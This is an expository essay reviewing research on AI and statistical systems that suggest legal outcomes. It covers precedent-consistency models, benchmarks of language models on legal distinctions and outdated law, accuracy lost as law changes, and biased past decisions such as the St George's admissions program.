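By this standard, each of the 1,000 decisions in the record of deposit disputes conflicts with at least one other. Thirty landlords won with no inventory, and since no landlord can have less evidence, the standard requires every landlord to win. It also requires every tenant to win, because sixty tenants won against a signed inventory with photographs. A simple trained model still matched 79% of the decisions.

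The two methods treat exceptions differently. In the trained model, the 60 tenants who won despite a signed inventory lower the landlord's estimated chance of winning to 85%. In the result model, one such tenant has the same effect as 60, and 340 decisions for the landlord don't outweigh it. Adding decisions doesn't help, because a new decision can never cancel what an old one forces. Someone has to remove the old decision or find the factor that explains it.

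### How the theory fits real data

Van Woerkom and colleagues wrote software that applies the result model to a dataset and counts the consistent cases, those whose outcome no other case contradicts. The software needs a direction for each dimension, for example whether being older counts for or against someone. It mostly got these directions by fitting a logistic regression to the data and checking whether each dimension's weight was positive or negative.

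| Dataset | Cases | Source of the outcomes | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5,873 | Whether the person reoffended | 8.1% |
| COMPAS, age and previous offences only | 1,342 | Whether the person reoffended | 4.2% |
| The same, with new labels | 907 | A written rule | 100% |
| Dutch law on compensation for harm | 1,024 | A written rule | 98.6% |
| Fictional welfare benefit | 99,988 | A written rule | 48.5% |
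| The same, without three troublesome facts | 96,348 | A written rule | 100% |

COMPAS is software that American courts have used to assess the risk that a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published a dataset that records whether people scored by the software committed another offence within two years. Much of the dataset's inconsistency comes from a few people whose outcomes were unlikely. One was a 23-year-old man with 11 previous offences who didn't reoffend. Almost everyone else looked less likely to reoffend than he did, so his case forces the outcome "won't reoffend" for 4,036 people, of whom 1,765 did reoffend. A 49-year-old woman with no previous offences did reoffend, and her case forces the opposite outcome for about 5,000 people.

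The low consistency isn't surprising because, as van Woerkom and colleagues point out, one person's conduct doesn't bind the next. To check that this was the problem, they kept the ages and previous offences but replaced the real outcomes with those predicted by a simple rule. The rule predicted reoffending for anyone aged 18 to 20, anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. Consistency rose from 4.2% to 100%. The theory suits records of judgments about people, such as bail rulings, better than records of what those people did next, such as missing court dates.

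The welfare data shows that a written rule isn't enough by itself. The fictional benefit pays pensioners' travel costs when they visit a spouse in hospital. The hospital must be less than a certain distance away if the spouse is an in-patient, and at least that far away if the spouse is an out-patient. Greater distance therefore helps some claimants and hurts others, so it has no fixed direction as a dimension. The pension age also depends on sex. When van Woerkom and colleagues removed distance, type of patient and sex, and simplified the rule to match, every case became consistent.

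Even a fact that favors one outcome on its own may favor the other when combined with another fact. Van Woerkom and colleagues borrow an example from Prakken and Sartor (1998), in which rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging, but rain on a hot day may be a reason to go. The result model does not allow for such reversals, so it can force the wrong outcome when they occur.

A highly consistent record can still leave many new cases unsettled. Another dataset describes 7,010 customers of a fictional phone company and whether they left. It was 59.2% consistent when the software set the directions by simple correlation, and 95.6% when it used logistic regression. But under logistic regression, 6,009 of the customers were *landmarks*, cases whose outcome the rest of the record does not force. Contradictions were rare because few of the cases could be compared with one another. COMPAS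 had the opposite problem. It had only 88 landmarks, but its cases mostly forced both outcomes.

None of these datasets consists of decisions by real courts or adjudicators. The near-perfect scores come from outcomes that a rule generated without exceptions, but adjudicators make exceptions and mistakes, so a real record could score almost anywhere between 8% and 100%. However, Van Woerkom and colleagues mention that the Dutch national police have built the model into a system that helps staff classify web shops as fraudulent or not, with a person still involved in the decision.

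### Choosing the factors and finding them in a file

The result model works only after someone has decided what the factors are. If nobody thought of an outside cause when setting up the record, the tenant with the burst pipe has no factors in their favor. This tenant must then lose if any past landlord won with a signed inventory and photographs. The result model is no better than a statistical model at detecting an unrecorded fact, and its answer is firmer because it requires the landlord to win instead of giving odds of 85%.

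Someone also has to find the factors in each file. The builders of the early systems did this by hand, and language models are the obvious replacement. Zhang and Ashley tested whether three small open models, with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters, internally represent CATO's factors when processing text about them. They had another model write thousands of short business stories, each built around one factor, then trained simple classifiers to identify each story's factor from a model's internal numbers. The classifiers identified all 26 factors almost perfectly.

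But a classifier that used only words and pairs of words, without a language model, did almost as well. The stories were two to four sentences long and stated their factor fairly openly, for instance that a company kept its specifications on a shared drive with no access controls. A real case file may run to hundreds of pages and mix several factors, and the parties will often disagree about whether a factor is present. In a deposit dispute, the whole argument may be about whether a stain counts as wear and tear, so whoever enters "wear and tear" in the record has already decided much of the case.

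Some factors are easy to confuse. CATO has one factor for a secret that a competitor could have learned by taking the product apart, and another for a defendant who did learn it that way. A person or program that mixes them up changes the list of distinctions between cases, and therefore what outcome the past cases require.

### Which distinctions matter most

Under the result model, any distinction is enough to stop a past case from forcing the outcome. This is cautious, but it leaves open many cases that lawyers would consider easy. Suppose the past landlord won with a signed inventory and photographs, and the new landlord has only photographs. The missing inventory is a distinction, but the new landlord can reply that the photographs prove the same thing, the state of the flat when the tenancy began.

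CATO could produce replies like this because it arranged its factors in a hierarchy. Each factor is evidence about a broader concern, such as whether the company tried to keep the information secret. Each concern bears on a legal issue, such as whether the information was a trade secret.

Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, turned the idea into exact rules. A lawyer can *emphasise* a distinction if it supports a concern for which the same side has no effective support in the other case. The opponent can *downplay* it if that side has other support in that case, either for this concern or for another that the distinction bears on. A distinction is *significant* if a lawyer can emphasise it and the opponent can't downplay it. Links in the hierarchy may be strong or weak, and a factor's weak support for a concern doesn't count if an opposing factor in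 the same case has a strong link to that concern.

In one worked example, a company sued a former employee and lost because it had taken no security measures. A second company also took none and had signed an agreement waiving confidentiality, but its former employee knew that the information was confidential. This knowledge is a distinction between the cases. It helps show that the defendant had notice of confidentiality, a point on which the first company had nothing in its favour. The distinction is significant because the second company's lawyer can emphasise it and the employee's lawyer can't downplay it.

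Zhang and colleagues then tested six language models from 2025 on three tasks, using 253 artificial pairs of cases for each task. Each case had four factors. In the first task, the model had to list all the distinctions. In the second, it had to decide whether a given distinction was significant. In the third, it had to list all the significant distinctions. The prompt listed the factors, so the models didn't have to find them in a text. For the second and third tasks, the prompt also included the hierarchy, the definitions and a procedure to follow.

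| Model | All distinctions | One distinction | All significant distinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 64.82% | 11.46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 85.77% | 21.74% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 100% | 77.08% | 22.53% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92.09% | 23.32% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 100% | 78.66% | 33.99% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | 100% | 30.04% | 0.00% |

Although the models could all find the differences between cases, none could reliably identify which ones mattered. In one example that Zhang and colleagues examined, gpt-oss-120b wrongly classified the fact that the two companies' products were identical as significant. It had overlooked the use of invasive techniques to get the information in the past case, a factor that supported the same legal issue by a different route through the hierarchy.

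Scores in the last column are lower partly because a model got no credit if it missed one significant distinction or included one that wasn't significant, so small errors add up. If GPT-5 judged each of four distinctions correctly 92% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all four right 72% of the time. With eight, the most that two such cases can have, it would succeed 52% of the time, but it scored 23%. Accumulated errors therefore explain only part of the drop, unless the distinctions in the third task were also harder.

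Longer reasoning wasn't a reliable sign of a better answer. On the second task, GPT-5 produced 45% more reasoning text when it was wrong than when it was right. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced slightly more when it was right, although Zhang and colleagues describe longer reasoning on wrong answers as a consistent pattern.

Newer models have since replaced all six, so these scores can't show how well current models would do. Zhang and colleagues produced the correct answers to these puzzles more simply, with an ordinary program that applies the rules exactly. An institution that already had the factors and the hierarchy could run a program like that and use the language model only to read the files. It is harder to know how a model behaves when it has to find the decisive fact in a written account.

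### Edits that should and should not change the outcome

A tester can check a system by changing one detail of a case and seeing whether the suggestion changes when it should. Adding a burst pipe to the tenant's account should move the suggestion towards the tenant, but changing the colour of the carpet should have no effect. The tester knows the right response in advance, unlike someone who tries the same edits on a live case. In *LJPCheck*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) applied functional tests, a related idea from software engineering, to five models that predict court judgments and found vulnerabilities in them.

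Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Changes Matter?*, ran both kinds of test on Chinese criminal law. The model had to list the articles of the criminal code that applied to a case. To test edits that should matter, they prepared 8,000 pairs of short cases, each with an original and an edited version. In one pair, the edited version adds that the defendant turned himself in, so Article 67 now applies. Some pairs combine several edits, so a wrong answer doesn't always show which change the model missed.

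For the edits that should not matter, the researchers added text meant to mislead the model but left the facts and the law of the case unchanged. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on its own and with two kinds of extra help in the prompt. They also tested LexGuard, a system they built around the same model.

| System | Exactly the right articles after an edit that should matter | Same answer after added text that should not matter |
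|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 69% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 with a legal reasoning procedure | 71% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 with worked examples | 74% | 7% |
| LexGuard | 77% | 26% |

The paper also reports a score called change alignment, which was 74% for GPT-5.2 and 84% for LexGuard. The formula in the main text counts any change of answer as a success, even from one wrong article to another, but an appendix defines the score differently. The share of exactly right answers is easier to interpret, and on that measure GPT-5.2 was wrong after almost a third of the edits.

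These figures probably come from far fewer than 8,000 pairs, since LexGuard's results by type of edit cover only 296 instances. LexGuard did worst on edits to the defendant's state of mind or role in the crime, where its average score for picking the specific offence was 51%, compared with 81% for edits to what the defendant did. However, only 24 instances involved state of mind or role.

The results for edits that should not matter are much weaker evidence. Text written to mislead a model tests its resistance to manipulation, and a model that fails this test may still ignore irrelevant details such as the colour of a carpet. The reported figures are also inconsistent. Overall, LexGuard was right both before and after the added text in 16% of cases, but in the detailed breakdown it was right after the added text in at most 6% of cases in any group.

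Chen and colleagues also tested whether the systems could choose between similar offences, such as theft and fraud. When at least one of a group of similar articles applied, GPT-5.2 picked exactly the right ones 59% of the time and LexGuard 89%. GPT-5.2's usual mistake was to leave out an article that applied.

LexGuard divides the work much as the trade secret puzzles suggest. One language-model agent reads the case as a prosecutor would and another as a defence lawyer would, and each lists facts and the articles of law that might apply. A logic solver, a conventional program, then checks whether the facts meet each article's conditions. For drug dealing, it starts with the rule for the largest quantities and works down until it finds one that the facts satisfy. None of the conditions mention the defendant's wealth or ethnicity, so neither can directly affect the solver's result. The system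 covers only written statutes, and Chen and colleagues leave past cases to future work.

The solver can still only work with the facts the agents give it. The paper's demonstration concerns a man accused of selling two grams of methamphetamine. According to the case text, he was arrested and confessed, and he had earlier been through administrative detention and compulsory drug treatment. The agents instead listed that he had turned himself in and had several previous convictions. The solver treated both statements as true and confirmed that the articles on voluntary surrender and repeat offending applied. The first error could shorten his sentence, and the second would lengthen it.

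## How much accuracy is lost as law and circumstances change?

Developers can test a system only on past cases, but adjudicators will use it on future ones. How closely a test score matches the system's accuracy in use depends partly on which past cases the developer sets aside for the test.

### Random and chronological splits

In a *random split*, the developer shuffles the record, trains the model on most of the cases and tests it on the rest. The training and test cases then come from the same years and reflect the same mix of rules. In a *chronological split*, the developer trains the model on the earlier cases and tests it on the later ones, which is closer to real use.

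Suppose a record like the one of deposit disputes covers ten years, with 100 disputes a year, and the new rule on unsigned inventories takes effect at the start of the ninth year. Landlords with an unsigned inventory win 40% of the time in the first eight years and 70% in the last two, or 46% overall. A model trained on a random sample of the record suggests "tenant" for this group, which matches 54% of the group's test decisions. Across all three kinds of evidence, the model matches about 77% of test decisions.

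A model trained on the first eight years also suggests "tenant" for this group. When tested on the last two years, it matches only 30% of the decisions in the group and 70% of decisions overall. The two models make identical suggestions, but the random split makes their accuracy look seven points higher. If the rule stays in force, adjudicators in the eleventh year will get 70% accuracy.

A random split can overstate a more flexible model's accuracy by even more. If the model uses the full text of decisions, it can learn the new rule from some ninth-year decisions and apply it correctly to others from that year. The developer finds out that the model can follow the rule once adjudicators have applied it many times, but not how it would have handled the first dispute under that rule.

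A chronological split measures only the accuracy lost to changes that happened within the record. If the record ends the day before a new rule takes effect, both kinds of split will give a reassuring score that doesn't reflect the rule's effect.

### Facts written after the outcome

Research on predicting judgments has another weakness, which no split of the data corrects. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, note that existing studies typically give the model facts that a judge has already determined. In a live dispute, the tenant says the carpet was worn and the landlord says the tenant burned it. A judgment may say only that the tenant burned the carpet, so a model given that fact skips the hard part, which is deciding whose account is true. The employment tribunal summaries that Watson and colleagues examined also came from judgments.

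All the court data in this section comes from judgments too, so the scores are probably higher than a live system would get from the parties' own papers. The effect on the measured losses in accuracy is less clear. Judges in every period write after deciding, so some of the advantage should cancel out in a comparison of two periods. But judges also change how they write, so a model that relies on their wording can lose accuracy even if the law and the disputes stay the same.

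### Ukrainian courts before and after the invasion

The largest measured loss comes from Ukraine. In the single-author preprint *Temporal Concept Drift in Legal Judgment Prediction*, Ovcharov (2026) divided about 428,000 civil and commercial decisions into three periods. The pre-war period runs from 2008 to 2013, and the "hybrid war" period runs from 2014, when Russia annexed Crimea, to 2021. The last period covers the full-scale invasion from 2022 to 2026, when martial law altered court procedure.

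Ovcharov trained each model on decisions from one of three periods and tested it on the latest tenth of the cases from each period. Each model used the facts section of a decision to predict whether the court had granted the claim in full, granted it in part or dismissed it.

The scores are in macro-F1, as in the employment tribunal study. It combines two measures. For dismissals, *precision* is the share of the model's "dismissed" predictions that are right, and *recall* is the share of actual dismissals that the model finds. The F1 for dismissals is

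F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 for each outcome. If the three outcomes are equally common, random guessing scores about 33. The table shows the results for XLM-R Large, a multilingual language model of 560 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

| Trained on | Pre-war cases | Hybrid-war cases | Invasion cases |
|---|---|---|---|
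| Pre-war | 68.2 | 54.1 | 41.0 |
| Hybrid war | 73.2 | 66.4 | 51.4 |
| Invasion | 68.6 | 64.3 | 59.1 |

The score of the model trained on pre-war cases fell by 27.2 points when it was tested on the invasion cases, to not far above guessing. Old training data explains only part of that drop, because the invasion cases were harder for every model. Even the model trained on cases from that period scored only 59.1. The pre-war model scored 18.1 points lower than that on the same cases, which is a better estimate of the loss caused by old training data. The other 9.1 points reflect the harder cases.

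In the other direction, the model trained on invasion cases scored 68.6 on pre-war cases, slightly better than the model trained on pre-war cases. Ovcharov's explanation is that new statutes and procedures mostly add to the old ones instead of abolishing them. A model can therefore learn about old law as well as new from recent decisions.

If that is right, much of the loss may be due to covariate shift, in which new kinds of dispute and new vocabulary arrive while familiar disputes still end as they used to. The title calls it "concept drift", in which the same facts lead to a different outcome. But under concept drift, a model that had learned the new outcome should fail on old cases just as the old model fails on new ones, and the result was lopsided. Ovcharov gives charges of collaborating with the enemy as one example of what changed, but these can't explain much of the loss because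 the dataset has no criminal cases.

The study has other weaknesses. A much simpler program, which counts words and gives more weight to rarer ones, beat the language models in every period, scoring 86.5 on pre-war cases, 83.7 on hybrid-war cases and 69.3 on invasion cases. XLM-R processes at most 512 word fragments and splits each Ukrainian legal term into three to five, so it may have processed only the opening of a long file. The word counter used the full text, and Ovcharov suggests that it could pick up phrases that state the outcome. Still, word counting lost 27.9 points in Ovcharov's earlier work, so the drop isn't peculiar to XLM-R.

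Scores for models trained and tested on the same period also differ between the paper's tables. XLM-R Large scores 68.9 on hybrid-war cases in one table and 66.4 in another. Differences of two or three points are too small to cast doubt on a drop of 27, but they make small comparisons in the study unreliable. Few courts go through an invasion, and a system for deposit disputes in a peaceful country would probably lose accuracy more slowly, though the study can't show by how much.

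### What retraining can repair

Ovcharov also retrained models on the three periods in chronological order. XLM-R Large's score on invasion cases rose from about 42 to 61, and it kept its accuracy on pre-war cases. In reverse order, its score on invasion cases fell from 62 to 50 because later training on old decisions overwrote what it had learned from the new ones. These results come from only one or two training runs each. When Ovcharov first trained the smaller XLM-R model on Swiss judgments, its scores rose in every period, but it still lost 21 points between pre-war and invasion cases.

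Other researchers have designed training methods around time. ChronosLex (2024) updates a model one period at a time and adds techniques that limit forgetting. LexTempus (2025) leaves the main model unchanged and attaches small modules to it, creating a new one when the statistics of incoming legal text shift. Another component selects the modules that suit each question. Ovcharov describes PILOT (2024) as building time into the search for precedents instead. Prior and colleagues observe that ChronosLex and LexTempus can adapt only after new law has appeared in their training data.

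That delay can be long. In the original deposit record, landlords won 120 of the 300 disputes with an unsigned inventory. Under the new rule, they win 70% of such disputes. If the operator adds every new decision to the record and retrains the model, the landlords' share of wins in these disputes passes 50% only after 150 more of them. If unsigned inventories remain as common as before, that takes 500 disputes of all kinds. Until then, the system keeps suggesting "tenant", and about 105 of those 150 suggestions are wrong.

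The operator could shorten the delay by discarding the old decisions on unsigned inventories, after which a few dozen new ones might be enough. But someone would first have to notice the new rule and work out which decisions it affects. The calculation also assumes that adjudicators decide the new disputes independently. If they follow the outdated suggestions, their decisions will reinforce the old rule in the model.

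### How much of a record goes out of date

When past decisions rest on statutes, researchers can check how often the text of those statutes has changed. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) took 156,650 Thai court decisions and compared the statute sections they cited, as in force on the day of each decision, with the text of 1 September 2026. In 50.7% of the decisions, at least one cited section had changed or disappeared. The figure was 67.1% for the Supreme Court, whose decisions in the sample go back to 1935, and 23.3% for a specialised appeal court whose decisions start in 2016.

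Many amendments change a law's wording but not its rule. The section of Thailand's civil code that divides marital property equally on divorce used to refer to "the man and the woman" and now refers to "each spouse". A couple's dispute over two plots of land ends the same way under both texts. By contrast, an amendment to the Bankruptcy Act changed a single cross-reference and removed a protection for buyers who had acted in good faith.

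Akarajaradwong and colleagues tested the effect of such changes. They gave 13 openly available language models the facts of decided cases and the statute sections the court had relied on, in either the old or the current text. A panel of three other language models marked the answers out of 10 on the Thai Bar Council's scale. Among 759 cases with amended sections, scores with the current text were 0.45 points lower in the 428 where the amendment had changed the rule that mattered, and no lower in the 331 where it had changed only the wording. (The paper attributes the sorting of amendments to its authors in one place and to a "judge" in another.) Where the legislature had repealed a cited section, scores were 0.79 points lower.

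The effect on the verdict was smaller. With the wrong text, agreement with the court fell from 59.2% to 57.6% in cases with amended sections, and from 58.4% to 53.9% in those with repealed ones. Most of the lost points came from weaker reasoning. The models also kept citing nearly the same sections after a rule changed, so an adjudicator who checked only the section numbers would probably miss the problem.

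The 50.7% figure therefore overstates how many of these decisions would mislead a system because of an amendment. It also misses decisions that would mislead a system for another reason, since a higher court can reinterpret a section whose text hasn't changed. An operator could compare old and new texts to decide which past decisions to review first, but the size of an edit is a poor guide, as the bankruptcy example shows.

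### When a model should change its answer

Just after a legislature revises a statute, no court has applied the new text, so a developer has no decisions to test a model against. *LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by applying *metamorphic testing*, a form of the edit tests described earlier, to revisions of the law. For example, if a legislature removes a condition from an offence, a defendant who escaped conviction only because that condition was not met should now be convicted.

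The LawShift benchmark breaks articles of law into six parts, such as the person covered, the action and the penalty, and defines 31 types of revision. Some widen or narrow an article's scope, some add or remove a condition, and some change the penalty. The benchmark tests five models that predict judgments, including language models and older neural networks.

Han and colleagues found the models reliable when a revision should not change the outcome, but much less reliable when it should. A model that ignored revisions would show the same pattern, because it would pass every test of the first kind and fail every test of the second. Large language models adapted better than the others only when the revision changed the sentence. All the models did worse when a change was implicit in the wording than when it was explicit, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the models may be matching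 keywords.

### When the old law still governs

China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier statutes, but courts still apply those statutes to many disputes about events before 2021. For example, a court deciding a case in 2023 over a guarantee given in 2016 may need to apply the law in force in 2016.

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* introduces TALD-Bench, a benchmark built from 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. The courts applied the old statutes in half of them and the Civil Code in the other half. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and lists the provisions that apply. Its score is the number of provisions it gets right, in the right version, divided by the number that either it or the court listed. A wrong provision therefore lowers the score even if it comes from the right statute.

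All nine models in the main test had the large gap mentioned earlier between new-law and old-law cases. The table shows three of them, followed by two models from a later test of the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. For those two, it gives results at the reasoning setting where each scored best on old-law cases.

| Model | Old statutes govern | Civil Code governs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 82% |
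| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 | 24% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32% | 72% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 68% |

The newer models have narrowed the gap, but all 33 configurations in the later test still did worse on old-law cases. Such a weakness could easily go unnoticed in ordinary use. If 5% of a court's cases fell under the old statutes, Claude Opus 4.6 would score about 78% overall while getting almost none of those cases right.

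Missing knowledge doesn't seem to be the main cause. The benchmark also includes two short quizzes with two possible answers per question. The nine models were right at least 88% of the time when asked which statute a provision came from, and more than 80% of the time when asked which law governs a situation described in a sentence or two. The quiz questions state the issue, whereas a model given a case file has to detect that there is an issue.

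Most of the models did better when reminded to pay attention to when events happened and to whether a law applies retroactively, though the reminder didn't indicate which law to choose. At medium reasoning settings, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases rose from 13% to 50% and GPT-5.4's from 20% to 47%. Claude Opus 4.6, at its highest setting, rose only from 1% to 11%. A version of Qwen3-30B that doesn't reason before answering did slightly worse with the reminder.

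The experiment used the reminder only on old-law cases, so it can't rule out that the reminder simply made models favour old law, which would have lowered their scores on new-law cases. The later test suggests such a trade-off is possible. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 12% on old-law cases and 79% on new-law ones. At the medium reasoning setting, it scored 41% and 68%. It gained more than it lost, so it got better at telling the two kinds of case apart, but it also made more mistakes on new-law cases. At the maximum setting, its old-law score fell back to 33%.

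### One explanation for two opposite errors

In some studies models keep applying old law, and in others they apply new law too readily. Prior and colleagues built their German benchmark to test for both errors. In one of its questions, a tenant objects by e-mail in February 2025 to a landlord's notice to leave. Until the end of 2024 such objections needed a handwritten signature, so a model trained only on earlier law would wrongly reject this one. In another question, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. A change in the law that August allowed such orders, so a model applying today's rule would wrongly approve the officer's order.

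Both errors would follow if a model gives the most common answer in its training text without first checking which rule governs the case. Soon after an amendment, it would still apply the old rule, because most of that text states it. Some years later, when most of the text states the new rule, the model would apply that rule even to events that came before the amendment.

Good evidence supports the second half of that explanation, the missing question. In TALD-Bench, the models could state the rules but didn't apply them until something drew their attention to dates. Reminders also made four openly available models less certain of their next word where their reasoning touched on versions of the law, as one would expect if they had previously settled the matter too early. Ahmed and colleagues found that changing the date of a question hardly affected the answers, which is also consistent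 with this explanation.

It is less clear that models fall back on the prevailing answer. Chinese courts had applied the older statutes for years, so text about them can't be scarce, yet the models preferred the Code. Perhaps they have learned to treat whatever is current as the answer. Prior and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added invented publication dates to passages without changing the content, and language models ranked the newer-looking ones higher. Ahmed and colleagues also found that outdated documents misled models, which shows that a rule supplied to a model can outweigh the one it would otherwise have used.

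The German study doesn't settle the matter either, because it tested the two errors on different models. A researcher could separate the two accounts by testing a model on a recent amendment that appears in only a few of its training texts. The model would apply the old rule if it follows the most common answer in its training texts, and the new rule if it is biased toward newer rules.

Operators don't have to wait for that result, because both explanations support choosing the applicable version of the law for the model. Prior and colleagues extracted the date of the facts from each question and let the model search only the statutes in force on that date, which substantially improved answers to every type of question. Ordinary web search improved answers inconsistently and made models favour newer law in the historical cases.

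*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* points out that a date filter works only with the right date, and choosing that date can be a legal question. Under China's transitional rules, the Civil Code governs disputes over how a party performed a contract after the Code took effect, even if the contract was signed before then. A filter set to the signing date would give the model only the old law.

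## What if the past decisions were wrong?

A system can apply the right version of the law and still repeat adjudicators' mistakes. In a deposit dispute, the tenant doesn't have to pay for fair wear and tear. Suppose an auditor rereads the 400 disputes in which the landlord had a signed inventory and photographs. In 180 of the 340 that landlords won, the adjudicator saw that a carpet was spotless in the photographs and worn when the tenant left, and awarded the landlord the money without asking whether ordinary use had caused the wear. Ordinary use had caused it, so those tenants should have won. The auditor finds nothing wrong with the other 220 decisions in the group, or with the 600 where the landlord had weaker evidence.

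Landlords with a signed inventory and photographs won 85% of these disputes but should have won 160 out of 400, or 40%. The 85% is still a good forecast of what an adjudicator will decide, but an adjudicator who follows the suggestion "landlord" will be wrong in six cases out of ten.

### An accuracy test that rewards the mistake

The developer's test can't reveal this, because the cases set aside for testing have the same mistaken labels as the rest. The table compares the trained system with an imaginary one that accounts for wear and tear and is right about all 400 disputes.

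| System | Matches the decision | Matches the correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the record | 340 (85%) | 160 (40%) |
| Always right | 220 (55%) | 400 (100%) |

A developer who chose between the systems by test score would choose the wrong one. Checking calibration wouldn't help either, because landlords won 85% of the cases in which the system gives them an 85% chance of winning.

Over all 1,000 disputes, the trained system's suggestions match the decision 79% of the time and the correct outcome 61% of the time. A system that ignored the evidence and always suggested "tenant" would be right 69% of the time.

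### Random mistakes and shared ones

Mistaken labels do the most damage when they mostly favour the same side. In a group of similar cases, let *q* be the share that landlords should win. Let *a* be the rate at which adjudicators wrongly reject landlords who should win, and *b* the rate at which they wrongly favour landlords who should lose. The share of "landlord" labels is then

P(landlord) = *q* × (1 − *a*) + (1 − *q*) × *b*

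If landlords should win 90% of disputes and adjudicators wrongly decide 10% of the cases each side should win, landlords' share of past wins is 0.81 + 0.01, or 82%. The system is less confident than it should be, but it favours the right side. In the audited group, *q* is 40%, *a* is zero and *b* is 75%, because adjudicators wrongly decided 180 of the 240 disputes that tenants should have won. Landlords' share is then 0.40 + 0.45, or 85%, so the system favours landlords even though tenants should have won most of these disputes.

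A larger record reduces the effect of chance but not of a mistake that the past decisions share. With 40,000 such disputes instead of 400, the estimate would still be close to 85%, with a smaller margin of error.

### The admissions program at St George's

The mistake decision-makers share may be a prejudice. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, of St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program to screen applicants before interview. *A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), an editorial that the AI Incident Database reproduces in full, reports that he wanted to save work and remove inconsistencies between selectors. He studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

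The application form didn't ask about race, so the school inferred it from the applicant's surname and place of birth. The program then gave women and applicants from ethnic minorities a lower chance of an interview, whatever their academic record. Lowry and Macpherson point out that it introduced no new bias and only reflected what the selectors were already doing. It met the standard its developer had set, which was close agreement with the panel.

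In *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (Collier, 2020), Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, describes how he discovered the problem. In November 1986 he walked past an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked him to mark one applicant as male and white, and the program gave a score of 19. With the same applicant marked as female and non-white, the score was 37. A high score was bad, so the applicant would get an interview as a white man but not as a non-white woman. Collier had changed two things at once, but Evans told him that race counted much more than sex.

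This is the kind of edit test described earlier. It worked where a comparison with past decisions had failed, because Collier only needed to know that the answer shouldn't depend on race or sex, not which applicants deserved an interview.

Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. The Commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of the roughly 2,000 applicants each year may have missed out on an interview purely because of their sex or race. Hansard's *St. George's medical school*, a government answer in Parliament, says that the school accepted the findings and revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

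Statistics on the school's students would not have revealed that the program discriminated. About 12% of them had non-European-sounding names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and St George's looked better than most of its rivals. The Commission recommended adding a question about racial origin to the national application form, because the share of minority students shows little about discrimination unless their share among applicants is also known.

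### Decision-makers who disagree

The labels can also be unreliable because adjudicators disagree. Suppose two offices handle the 300 disputes over unsigned inventories. The northern office decides 120 of them and always accepts the inventory, while the southern office decides 180 and never does. If nothing in the record distinguishes the two offices' cases, the model gives every landlord a 40% chance of having the inventory accepted, which matches neither office's practice.

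If the record includes the flat's postcode, a flexible model will learn that postcodes predict the outcome. It will give northern landlords 100% and southern ones 0%, and its accuracy in this group will rise from 60% to 100%. The model has only learned which office will decide the case, but its predictions will seem to reflect a fact about the flat, and the developer will see a great improvement.

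When the law leaves room for judgment, two judges can apply the same principles to the same facts and impose different sentences without either being wrong. Justice Heydon made this point in a 2010 decision of the High Court of Australia, the country's highest court, about how far past sentences should guide new ones.

### Australian judges on past sentences

In *Hili v The Queen*, tax evaders appealed against their prison terms. Prosecutors had argued that federal offenders should normally serve 60–66% of their sentence before release, and the court below had accepted this as the "norm". The High Court of Australia rejected it. The judges wrote that the word "norm" was ambiguous because it could describe what courts had done or prescribe what they ought to do. They could find no basis in the statute for such a prescription, and if the norm was a description, they wanted to know which cases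 it described and why those were useful comparisons.

The same questions apply to a system's 85%. The judges also said that tables and graphs of past sentences don't help a sentencing judge, because they give the length of each sentence without the reasons for it. A history of sentencing shows the range that courts have imposed, but not that the range is correct. Quoting an earlier judgment, the court said that past sentences are "no more than historical statements of what has happened in the past".

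The High Court still expected judges to consult past cases. It quoted a former chief justice's view that outcomes "ought to depend as little as possible upon the identity of the judge". But it wanted courts to apply principles consistently, which doesn't require numerically similar sentences. The court then relied on past cases itself. Only one or two of the many cases prosecutors had cited were closely comparable, but the original sentences were so much lower than the sentences in those cases that the court agreed something must have gone wrong. The Judicial Commission of NSW's *Special Bulletin 9* (2015) accordingly describes the pattern of past sentences as a yardstick for checking a proposed sentence. On this view, a search tool that returns two close cases with their reasons is more useful to a judge than one that returns a percentage drawn from hundreds.

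*Hili* left open what a court should do when it concludes that the whole range of past sentences is wrong. The High Court of Australia faced that question in *Director of Public Prosecutions v Dalgliesh (a pseudonym)* (2017). A man had pleaded guilty to sexually abusing his partner's 13-year-old daughter, who became pregnant. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years for that offence, which carried a maximum of 25, and prosecutors appealed.

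Victoria's Court of Appeal compared the sentence with those in 12 other cases involving pregnancy, which ranged from four to seven years. It called the sentence extremely lenient but not wholly outside the permissible range, and dismissed the appeal. In the same judgment, it found that current sentences for the offence were so low that they revealed an error of principle. It would have found this sentence inadequate without hesitation if current practice had not constrained it.

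The High Court overturned the decision. It held that the need for reasonable consistency doesn't oblige a court to follow a range that is demonstrably contrary to principle. Victorian law required judges to consider current sentencing practice, but as one factor among several.

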